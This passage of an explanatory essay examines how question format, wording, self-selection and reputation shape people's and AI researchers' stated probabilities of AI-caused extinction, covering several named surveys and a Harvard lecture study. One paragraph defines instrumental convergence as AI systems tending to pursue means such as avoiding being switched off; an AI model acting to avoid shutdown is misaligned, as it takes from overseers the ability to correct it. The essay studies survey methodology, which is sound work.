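| None | 5% and 2% (the first survey) | To be tested |
| Common events, such as rolling a five or dying in a car crash | To be tested | To be tested |
| Rare events, such as death by lightning | To be tested | 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million (the follow-up) |

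If only the scale matters, answers will differ between the columns but not between the rows. The reverse will hold if only the examples matter. People may also give tiny answers only when they have both examples of rare events and a convenient way to write very small numbers, in which case answers will be around 1% or more in every condition except the bottom right.

If the scale and the examples contributed equally and their effects multiply, each alone would lower the median by a factor of about 870 (the square root of 750,000), from 5% to about 1 in 17,000. So the confound leaves the cause uncertain, but it doesn't make the original 5% reliable. Whichever change was responsible, an ordinary choice about how to ask the question changed the answer far more than any argument about AI is likely to.

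*Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, an online discussion of the institute's research plans, proposes a method that uses no examples. People would first choose an order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then narrow it down. This avoids relying on what they know about lightning, but the problem with the television question remains, because the researcher still has to decide where the list of ranges stops. The same discussion suggests showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% to extinction from any biological cause and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics would learn that she had attributed four fifths of the biological risk to nature, and could revise her answers.

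### Which format gives the better answer

The second set of answers may not be the more considered one, even though people gave it after learning something about small probabilities, because 1 in 15 million is a very bold claim. If the risk stayed at that level in every 78-year period, humanity could expect to last about 1.2 billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, without the added risk of having nuclear weapons. At a constant 5% per 78 years, humanity could expect to last about 1,500 years, which is a gloomy forecast but not an absurd one for a species that keeps inventing new weapons.

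Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a more general reason to distrust tiny probabilities. An argument that a catastrophe is nearly impossible delivers a tiny probability only if the argument is sound. If A stands for "the argument is sound", the full probability of the catastrophe X is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a respondent is 99.9% sure that her reasons for thinking humanity safe are good. If they are good, the risk is 1 in 15 million, and if they are bad, she would put it at 1%. The possibility that they are bad adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to the risk, so her overall probability should be about 150 times higher than her argument alone suggests. Ord and colleagues had physicists' calculations about the Large Hadron Collider in mind, and a survey respondent who has done no calculation has even less basis for an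 answer as low as 1 in 15 million. Still, this reasoning does not bring anyone's estimate back up to 5%.

The public's forecasts on questions that have since been settled give little reason to trust its answers in either format. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the educated public's score on the 38 tournament questions with known outcomes would put it around the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. Among those participants, though, people who did well on these short-term questions gave neither higher nor lower risks of catastrophe than people who did badly.

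A better test of the formats is to use them on rare events whose frequency is known. Karger tried this in the interview, asking Rodriguez for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After Karger mentioned that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is about 1 in 50,000. This is only one guess by one person, but it shows that a rare example can raise an answer, rather than lower it, and make it more accurate.

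Plenty of evidence shows that format affects people's answers even when the correct answer is known and nothing frightening is at stake. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson had people convert proportions below 1% between decimals, frequencies and displays of dots, and found several distinct biases in five experiments. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* reports that laypeople can be highly accurate about numbers they have just seen, but their accuracy depends heavily on how they are asked. They did better when they drew the whole distribution on a screen than when they answered direct questions about its average or range.

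After the tournament, the institute made better methods for forecasting low probabilities one of its research priorities. In September 2024 Karger described a large experiment, led by the psychologist Pavel Atanasov, on questions whose answers could be checked. A few hundred people had taken part, and some formats seemed to produce more accurate forecasts than others. A year later the institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

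As of the 2024 interview, the researchers had not tried the second format on superforecasters or specialists. In a discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the specialists already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, and it fits one later result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow, so experts can give percentages below 1. But the public's answers fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. The experts' answers could fall by a factor a thousand times smaller, and 3% would still become about 1 in 20,000. The specialists' 3% and the superforecasters'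 0.38% both came from a question asked in percent, and until somebody runs the test, we won't know how much the format affected them.

### "Fifty-fifty" as a way of saying "I don't know"

Some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), argued that researchers who record this as a probability of 50% are treating a figure of speech as a measurement. Answers to probability questions often show a spike at exactly 50. The spike is larger when people come up with a number themselves than when they mark a printed scale from 0 to 100.

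The error from answering 50% is largest for rare events. In a 1997 national survey, American teenagers aged 15 and 16 put their chance of dying within a year at about 19% on average, when the real figure was below 0.1%. Answers of exactly 50% account for part of the overestimate.

Answering 50% to mean "don't know" inflates means much more than medians. If 10% of people do this and everyone else says 1%, the mean is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9%, but the median is still 1%. The tournament's figures for the public are medians, so this habit alone cannot explain them, but it can shift them. If a fifth of respondents answered this way, the median of the whole sample would be the answer at the 62nd or 63rd percentile of the others. If the others' answers range over several orders of magnitude, that could be much higher than their median.

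Researchers can try to stop people from using 50% this way by explaining the scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) told respondents before the forecasting questions that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not, and that 0% means it is certain never to happen. This helps people who misunderstand the scale, but those who understand it and have no opinion still have to give an answer.

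Such people are probably common. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), people in the UK listed, without prompting, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. An estimated 9% of adults named AI, about the same share as named natural disasters. The other 91% may have had a view of AI that didn't make their top three, but probably few of them had a percentage ready.

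### Feelings expressed as probabilities

People with no figure in mind may answer from feeling. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that emotional reactions to a danger depend on how vivid and near it is, and only weakly on how likely it is. In an experiment reported in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful electric shock. The median for avoiding the loss was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. The median for avoiding the shock was $7 at 1% and only $10 at 99%.

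If dread barely changes with probability, people can't infer a probability from how much dread they feel. Someone who feels slightly uneasy about AI can pick a number that looks small on the scale they are given, which might be 2% on one scale and one in several million on another. The public's two answers could therefore express the same mild unease.

The same probability can also feel different in different formats. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. 21% refused when they read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing violence, but 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would do so, presumably because they pictured the twenty violent patients. If frequencies frighten people more, someone who wants to express a given amount of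 fear would report a smaller probability as "1 in X" than as a percentage. That would lower the follow-up answers without any change in what people believe or feel.

The *affect heuristic*, named by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, is the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits by whether one likes it. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues gave people information about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although they had learned nothing about the risk. So people could give a low estimate of extinction because they like chatbots, or a high one because they dislike technology companies.

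The affect heuristic differs from response substitution in whether people believe the answer they give. Someone who concludes that AI is dangerous because she dislikes it believes her answer, however poor her reason. With response substitution, someone who gives a high number only to express worry might think the real odds are much lower.

A correlation between worry and stated probability would not distinguish these explanations, because people who sincerely expect a catastrophe will also worry about it. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of American online workers, aimed to find out whether people who think extinction is more likely also want the government to give it more priority, but any of the explanations would predict that. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could let half the respondents say how worried they are before asking for the probability,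 as in the unasked-question technique from the partisan studies. This should lower their numbers if they had been using the probability to express worry. If they had been using their worry to work out the probability, the reminder should leave their numbers unchanged or raise them.

Fear does not explain everything the public says about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel survey, the public's median estimate of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 35%, compared with 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. If the public's estimates mainly expressed a general dread of AI, they should be the highest of the three. They may be lower because the public knows less about how AI systems already fail, or because it finds 50 deaths less frightening than extinction.

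People's descriptions of their own answers don't help much in interpreting them. Karger recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan expressed optimism and then said about 15%. That is high compared with the survey answers, but Khan seems to have meant it as a low figure.

### An audience at Harvard before and after a lecture

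On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued for 13 minutes that such an AI would kill everyone. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees answered the same anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched.

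In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range after it.

Most people did not change their answer, even though the median rose by 20 points. Of the 89 respondents, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. When Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median of 89 answers is the 45th, so it jumps from 50% to 70% as soon as the 45th person crosses the 60% line, even if everyone else's answer stays the same. The median also doesn't show how divided the respondents were. After the event,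 35% of them answered below 40%, and at least half answered above 60%, since the median was above 60%. That leaves at most 13 people in the middle range.

The shift was much larger among people who said they had known little about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
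| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) The drop among the self-described experts comes from two people, and could easily be chance.

The probabilities these people gave are a poor guide to what the wider public would give. Most people who attend an event to hear that AI will kill everyone already take the idea seriously. Before the event, 93% of this audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 national poll with the same wording and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 is also a poor comparison, because the researchers typed in their own number and were not told to assume that development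 would go unimpeded.

The ranges may also have raised the answers. Only one of the seven is below 5%, so people who would say 4% and people who would say one in 30 million both have to pick the bottom option. The middle option was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which suits anyone who has no idea. Before the event, only 17% of people were very or completely confident in their estimate. Some of the movement from 50% to 70% may therefore be people who had no view at first and formed one during the evening. Confidence rose most among people who had known little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole group, which fits this explanation.

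Kestin and Soares interpret the shifts as real changes of belief, and there is a reasonable case for that. The surveys were anonymous. The people who moved most were those who found the arguments newest, as one would expect if the arguments persuaded people. And 61% of people gave the same answer before and after an hour of hearing about human extinction, so any pressure to agree can't have been overwhelming.

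Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure could still explain the pattern. Everyone in the room knew what answer the speaker wanted, and the speaker had helped write the questions they would answer. People with settled opinions might resist that pressure better than newcomers, which would produce the same pattern as learning. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone whose mind the lecture had just changed might decide in hindsight that she had known very little, which would create a link between ignorance and persuasion even if there had been none.

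Their other evidence is that people whose estimates rose also tended to grow more confident (a correlation of 0.29). This does not help much, because someone who was swayed by a good speaker or wanted to please would also feel surer. The likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 that they report for the overall shift does not help much either. It compares the observed split of 29 up and 6 down with a coin toss, so it shows that the upward movement was not due to chance, but not what caused it.

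Soares had an interest in the result because the study measured his persuasiveness as a speaker and he was one of the two people who analysed it. Kestin also helped to run the event. Their involvement is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, ideally with a sceptical speaker on another night, but only a weak reason to doubt the figures, which include unflattering ones about experts and about the majority who did not change their answers.

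The lecture may also have raised estimates by affecting the audience's mood. Johnson and Tversky found in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983) that people who had read a short newspaper story about a death gave higher estimates for many other dangers, including unrelated ones. A cheerful story lowered the estimates by a similar amount. A future version of the Harvard survey could ask about an unrelated danger, such as a house fire, before and after the talk. If that estimate also rose, it would suggest that the talk had changed the audience's mood as well as their knowledge of AI. A second survey, sent to people at home a month later, would show how many of the 29 still held their higher figure after the mood had passed and away from the speaker.

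## Two kinds of survey that give different pictures of AI researchers' fears

In January 2024, newspapers reported on a survey in which AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In March 2026, a different team reported that only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk, a catastrophe humanity would never recover from, as their biggest worry about AI. Respondents to the first survey had to give a probability, while those in the second described their worries in their own words.

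### Asking for a probability

The first figure comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. Respondents received $50 for about 16 minutes' work, and the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

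Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The most common version asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The third added a 100-year limit to the first.

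Nearly everyone also answered a broader question. Respondents had to assume that somebody will one day build machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | People | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar from AI, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
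| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the people who got the second question gave a mean answer 3 percentage points higher, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Naming a cause probably makes the catastrophe easier to picture. The medians make this effect look bigger than it is because people favour round numbers. When the share answering 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%, the median jumps from 5% to 10%.

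The last row is odd in the other direction. "Extremely bad" covers extinction and perhaps other disasters, and respondents had to assume that superhuman machines would arrive. Both differences should raise the probability, but the mean was little more than half that of the first question. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may have reminded people of other ways things could turn out. The effect is tiny compared with the one seen when members of the public switched from percentages to "1 in X", but the mean for AI researchers is still 9% or 16% depending on the question quoted.

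Wording also had a large effect on forecasts of when the machines would arrive. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance for fixed numbers of years. The first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second after 34. The researchers combined both formats and got a date of 2047 for machines that could do every task. A similar-sounding question about every occupation gave a date of 2116.

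### Newer figures

These answers are now three years old. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods that the results of a 2024 wave were "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the first extinction question and still compared their answers with those of the 2023 respondents.

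The best current source is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel survey, in which experts estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This event differs from the one in the 2023 survey because it includes catastrophes well short of extinction but excludes a takeover that disempowers everyone and kills few people.

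The survey didn't ask experts for a single risk figure covering all speeds of progress, but their answers allow a rough estimate. According to *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report on the same panel, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between about 4% and 8%. This estimate mixes means with medians and combines different waves of the survey. The weights are also disputed, because Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects to how the question limited people to three scenarios. Still, the estimate gives no sign that experts' answers have moved far from 5%.

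### Asking for a worry

The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), in which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

They took their sample from arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers. From 43,325 papers in four AI categories, posted between January 2020 and February 2024, they identified 165,226 authors and invited 99,516 of them at random. The survey ran for a month in the summer of 2024 and did not pay participants. Of the 7,595 people who started it, 5,318 finished. The researchers analysed the 4,260 who finished and ticked a consent box, and 3,718 of these wrote something in answer to the open question.

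The team sorted the answers by hand after trying software that did not work well. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned up to three to every answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 people, which was less than hype (5.1%).

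Some of those 126 people also mentioned other worries, since an answer could belong to three categories. But the category is narrower than the event in the 2023 survey. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which AI Impacts would have counted but the London team filed under disempowerment (1.0%). Another 4.0% of answers went under alignment and control, which covers whether AI systems will do what people want. Adding these two categories to the original one gives at most 8.4%, still below malicious use. The ranking also depends on how the team divided the answers, since malicious use and misuse would make up as much as a fifth of them if combined.

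The AI Impacts survey contains a result much like the London one. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports how 1,345 of the respondents rated eleven possible problems. AI-driven misinformation ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh. The two groups were also similarly optimistic overall. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes were likelier than bad ones, and in London, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

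### One set of beliefs, two headlines

A person can give extinction a 5% probability and still worry more about something else, just as a driver who knows she could die on the road may worry mainly about being late. The next table lists thirty invented researchers, each of whom names the serious harm she thinks is most likely in the next ten years.

| People | Chance that AI ever causes extinction or similar | Chance of that within ten years | Likeliest other harm within ten years | Biggest worry |
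|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1% | 0.1% | Wasteful hype, 60% | Hype |
| 9 | 5% | 0.5% | Misinformation, 80% | Misinformation |
| 7 | 10% | 1% | Malicious use, 80% | Malicious use |
| 4 | 30% | 5% | Job losses, 70% | Job losses |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | Malicious use, 90% | Malicious use |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | Job losses, 50% | Extinction |

A pollster who asks these people for a probability can accurately report a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, with 14 of the 30 at 10% or more. If the pollster asks for their biggest worry instead, the poll can just as accurately report that only 3% of researchers are most worried about extinction.

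The second figure depends heavily on what people take "worries" to mean. Suppose each of the thirty named the harm from which they expect the most deaths. Even someone who gives extinction only a 1% chance would expect 80 million deaths from it. That is far more than she is likely to expect from misinformation, so all thirty would name extinction, and the figure would rise from 3% to 100% without any change in their beliefs.

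This explanation fits a researcher at 5%, but many of the real respondents were far above that. With a median of 5%, the lower half of the answers averages at most 5%, so the upper half must average at least 27% to bring the overall mean to 16.2%. If just one in five people in that upper half had put extinction first, the London figure would have been about 10%. Perhaps they think the danger is decades away, as two of the invented researchers do, but they would still have to place it within the century, because the 100-year limit barely lowered the mean. The London sample may also have been less worried to begin with, or some people may have given a high number without believing it firmly enough to fear it.

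These surveys can't show whether the two pictures conflict, because no one answered both questions. A future survey could ask the open question first and then ask the same people for a probability. If many of those who answered 30% had first written "misinformation", the two pictures would be compatible. Reversing the order for half the sample would show how much the probability question influences the worries people report.

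### Whether the question presupposes the danger

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some required people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, and argued that almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption.

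The objection about the assumption applies only to the question with five outcomes. The three extinction questions don't include that assumption, and their means were higher, so there is no sign that it raised the numbers. But a danger can also seem serious simply because someone thought to ask about it, and that could have affected the answers to all four questions.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. He is right that a vague question lets each person imagine a different event, but the higher figures for loss of control suggest that adding a mechanism doesn't necessarily make the answers more sober.

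O'Donovan and colleagues argue more broadly that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as people with special access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also say that it reveals little about how uncertain or divided researchers are. That seems unfair, since the 2023 answers varied widely and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The rest of the criticism is stronger, because someone who thinks the main problem with AI is the power of a few companies could say so in London but could not express it as a probability of extinction.

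The case for asking directly is that an open question misses beliefs that people hold but don't volunteer. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, alongside surveys on other topics. The London question allowed only one answer, so it cannot show how many people would have put extinction second. O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the answers that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task.

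An agree-or-disagree question gives a third picture. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and others in which 36% of language-technology researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This question mentions the danger, as the 2023 survey did, but people who reject the idea can say so without choosing a number.

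The 2023 AI Impacts survey may already allow a direct test of prompting. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction. If they gave lower probabilities of extinction than the other half, that would suggest the order of the questions influenced the results.

### Who chose to answer

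Dietterich's refusal is also an example of *self-selection*, which distorts a survey when people's opinions affect whether they take part. Self-selection, differences in wording, and more than two years of AI progress probably all help explain why the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave a mean about three times the 16.2% here.

In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more, but about 85% of the people contacted never answered. The median for everyone contacted would be below 5% if fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't answer would have said 5% or more. So even a moderate difference between the two groups would be enough to bring the median below 5%, although it might still be 3% or 4%. It would be close to zero only if more than half of the people who didn't answer thought the danger negligible.

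AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the difference is large. The invitation did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction came up only on the third page, and many had probably left by then. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. When the group asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 replied, and two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research.

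Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the 2023 survey invitation. She suspected that mostly junior researchers with less to do answer such emails. She seems to be partly right. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in industry 61% as likely. But seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave for extremely bad outcomes, and researchers in industry and universities gave the same median. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have had quite different worries.

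Critics also point to the survey's funders, some of which support work on existential risk. Grace replied that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder. She added that much of the funding went to paying respondents, which makes a biased sample less likely.

The London survey is more exposed to self-selection. It offered no payment, and its authors acknowledge that people who like answering such questions may not be typical. AI Impacts compares its own 15% response rate with 4% for London, but this exaggerates the gap because the 15% includes everyone who gave any answer, while the 4% includes only the people in the final analysis. The share who started the London survey was 7.6%. The samples also differ because the London one included social scientists who study AI and people from other sciences who only use it.

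### Whether respondents had a number to report

The 2023 survey asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal". Those who chose "a little" or the lowest option, "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this"), gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as respondents as a whole.

AI Impacts treats this as evidence that the 5% figure did not come from worried enthusiasts, and it is good evidence of that. But it also suggests that many respondents made up their answer on the spot, perhaps writing 5% because it seemed a reasonable way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". People who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, perhaps because thinking about it changes people's answers, or because worried people think about it more.

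The results over time support the same conclusion. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. If respondents based their extinction estimates on their views of AI progress, losing 13 years of preparation should probably have raised those estimates. But the mean on the first extinction question rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. Only 149 people answered the first extinction question in 2022, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed.

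Grace considers a related worry, that people write 5% when they mean something minuscule. She replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or much more, which could hardly be a careless way of reporting a tiny probability. This is a good answer to the worry about rounding, but it doesn't show that people had a figure in mind before they saw the question.

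The fact that people answered the survey doesn't mean they reported what they believed, as the partisan experiments showed. They answered 96% of the questions they saw, on average, and could not skip the question with five outcomes.

Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and Grace largely agrees, saying that the forecasts are rough and that experts contradict themselves when a question's wording changes. She defends publishing them because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Even an improvised answer of 5% is enough to refute that claim, since someone who thought the idea absurd would have written zero, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk is 5%.

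Respondents may have improvised their worries too. Someone asked in the summer of 2024 for one worry about AI may have written down whatever was in the news that week. A worry is easier to produce than a probability, but a person's biggest worry could change from month to month.

### Familiarity with safety research

If many AI researchers have barely thought about catastrophic risk, those who know the arguments might answer differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out. The experts rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research and how far they agreed with nine statements, none of which required them to give a probability.

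One of the ideas was *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Another idea was *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

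Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research, rather than from disagreeing with it. But the correlation of −0.23 is weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and a few people may be responsible for most of it. About one in eleven respondents worked on AI safety, and most of those came from the fellowship programme through which Field ran the survey. Those working on safety averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else.

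If the safety researchers also scored two points higher on knowledge of instrumental convergence, and that knowledge made no difference to concern among them or among the other researchers, the correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.19 by a rough calculation. Leaving out the ten or so safety researchers would show whether the link holds among ordinary AI researchers.

The cause could also run the other way, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could attribute their fear to ignorance with about as much justification.

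Field also had people rate the statements again after reading one of four short passages. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and one was an ordinary news story. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. One might expect the warnings to have a larger effect if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, but they were brief extracts, and only 87 people reached the second set of ratings. With about 22 readers per passage, Field could have detected only a large change in opinion.

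## Forecasters with and without their names attached

A researcher who states her p(doom) on a podcast does so under her own name, and the figure may affect what colleagues, employers and journalists think of her. Economic forecasting is a good place to study how being named affects the forecasts people report, because economists predict the same quantities, such as next year's growth, in some surveys that publish their names and in others that keep them secret.

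Anyone can check a growth forecast once the government publishes the real figure, whereas an extinction forecast will never be scored. Economists who forecast growth therefore have to think about their score and their reputation together. Even with a score, reputation can push a forecaster towards what everyone else is saying or away from it.

### Why a forecaster might stay near the consensus

In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained why a manager might copy a colleague's decision against her own judgement. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013), a review of the theory, summarises the argument using two economists who forecast one after the other and want only to look well informed. Good economists study the evidence and so tend to reach the same conclusion, while bad ones make unrelated errors. A boss who sees two economists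 agree therefore has some reason to think both are good.

Suppose the first forecaster has predicted a boom, but the second privately expects a recession. If she predicts a recession and the boom arrives, she alone looks foolish. If she predicts a boom and the recession arrives, both were wrong, and their boss may blame misleading evidence that would have fooled anyone. So she predicts a boom and keeps what she knows to herself.

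Ottaviani and Sorensen found that a forecaster has a reason to shade her forecast toward the consensus even when she has no colleague to copy. Suppose the consensus is that the economy will grow by 2%, and an economist's own research points to 4%. She trusts the two equally, so her honest forecast is 3%. Her clients know she combines the two, so if she says 3%, they will work out that her research pointed to 4%. At the end of the year they will judge her by how close 4% was to actual growth. But she expects growth of 3%, so she would rather they thought her research had pointed to 3%. To give that impression, she has to forecast 2.5%, halfway between 2% and 3%.

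Clients who realize she is doing this will stop taking her figures literally. If she cares only about her reputation, she can credibly tell them whether her research points above or below the consensus, but not how far. Marinovic and colleagues mention a report in *The Economist* that a group of London dustmen had forecast the economy surprisingly well, and suggest that the dustmen had no reputation as forecasters to protect.

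In this theory, the clients eventually see the real growth figure, which limits how far a forecaster can shade her forecast. If they never saw it, forecasters who cared only about reputation would repeat the consensus, because departing from it might reveal an error in their research. By the same reasoning, a p(doom) from someone who cared only about reputation would carry no information about what that person privately thinks.

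A model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole gives the opposite result, even though its audience also judges people without seeing the outcome. People in the model know how good their own information is. Those with good information have reason to move far from the common view, so the audience takes a large move as a sign of good information, and people exaggerate to seem well informed. Theory alone therefore can't tell us whether concern for reputation makes people's unscored probabilities more alike or more spread out.

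It is also unclear which consensus someone stating a p(doom) would stay close to. A safety researcher whose colleagues mostly say 30% and an economist whose colleagues mostly say 1% might both believe 10%, but the researcher would report a higher figure and the economist a lower one.

### Why a forecaster might stand out

Business newspapers and magazines give forecasters a reason to make predictions that differ from their peers'. *Business Week* used to print its economists' forecasts at the end of each year, along with an article and photograph of the economist who had come closest the year before. *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a monthly newsletter that collects forecasts, held an annual dinner for its winner. Editors had little reason to embarrass the economists who did worst, who might then stop taking part.

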